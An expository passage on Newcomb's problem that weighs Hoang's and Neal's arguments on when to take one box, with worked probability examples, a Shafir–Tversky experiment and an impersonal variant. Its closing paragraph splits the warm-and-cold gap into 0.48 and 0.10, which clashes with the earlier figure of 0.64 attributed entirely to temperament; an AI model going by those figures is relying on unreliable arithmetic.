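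Suppose the predictor learns only whether Alice is warm or cold, and she herself doesn't know. Her own estimate is 0.5, while the predictor's forecast will be 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The variance of the forecast is 0.16 and the gap is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so she takes one box even with $200,000 in the visible box. If she already knows her temperament, the predictor knows nothing more than she does, so the variance is zero and she takes both boxes. If she thinks the predictor knows almost exactly what she will do, the gap approaches 1. When the visible box holds only $1,000, even a forecast of either 0.52 or 0.48 gives a gap of 0.0016, which is enough for her to take one box.

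Hoang calls these comparisons counterfactual, but he calculates them by conditioning on each choice, as an evidential agent does. In the example, the entire 0.64 gap comes from temperament. A functional agent who thought her temperament would have been the same whatever she decided would ignore this gap and take both boxes.

Face readers also rarely satisfy Hoang's assumptions. A driver may see a flicker in the traveller's face that the traveller can't feel, but the traveller knows things about his own history that the driver doesn't. Hoang leaves open what happens when each side knows things the other doesn't, though he expects that taking one box will still look better the more the predictor knows relative to the agent. He says the important condition is that the forecast is still strongly correlated with the choice once the agent has accounted for everything she knows.

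### Categories and simulations

Neal argues that a real predictor could achieve good accuracy without modelling anyone's thoughts, although the scheme would be difficult and costly to set up. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55% do. A predictor who forecasts the more common choice in each category is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. The raw gap between one-boxers' and two-boxers' chances of a one-box forecast is about 0.63, although everyone in a category gets the same forecast whatever they decide.

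He also describes an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The visible box held 20 points and the closed box might hold 250, so taking only the closed box had the higher expected score if one-boxers' chance of finding the 250 points exceeded two-boxers' by more than 0.08. The experimenters claimed that 92% of one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of two-boxers, a gap of 0.75. Even so, 35% of the participants took both boxes. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Its accuracy on other people would probably be lower, because they tested it on the same 40 people they had used to find it.

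If a player knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she should take both boxes under either evidential or causal decision theory. If she knows her category but not how its members usually choose, her own choice is evidence of how they choose, and so of the forecast. Neal still thinks she should take both boxes, because her choice and the forecast are correlated only through causes she cannot now change.

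He supports this with an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor puts $1 million in everyone's closed box if most people would take one box, and in nobody's otherwise. Suppose a player knows that either 80% or 20% of people would take one box, and thinks the two equally likely. If she considers herself typical, she has an 80% chance of the million when she takes one box and a 20% chance when she takes both, so an evidential player takes one box. But either everyone gets the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. A functional player would take one box only if she thought enough other people reasoned as she does for their shared conclusion to change what the majority does.

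Neal recommends taking one box only when the player might be the predictor's simulation. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of this and cares about what the real player receives, taking one box gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average, even under causal decision theory. By the same calculation, a chance slightly below one in a thousand would be enough.

A face reader who responds to the player's self-forecast fits neither of Neal's cases. The forecast can change with the decision, unlike a category, but it is not a full simulation, so Neal's causal reasoning still leads the player to take both boxes. In the warm and cold example, a functional decision theorist can agree with Neal about the 0.48 that comes from temperament and disagree about the remaining 0.10. Both would take two boxes if the visible box held $200,000, but only Neal would if it held $1,000.
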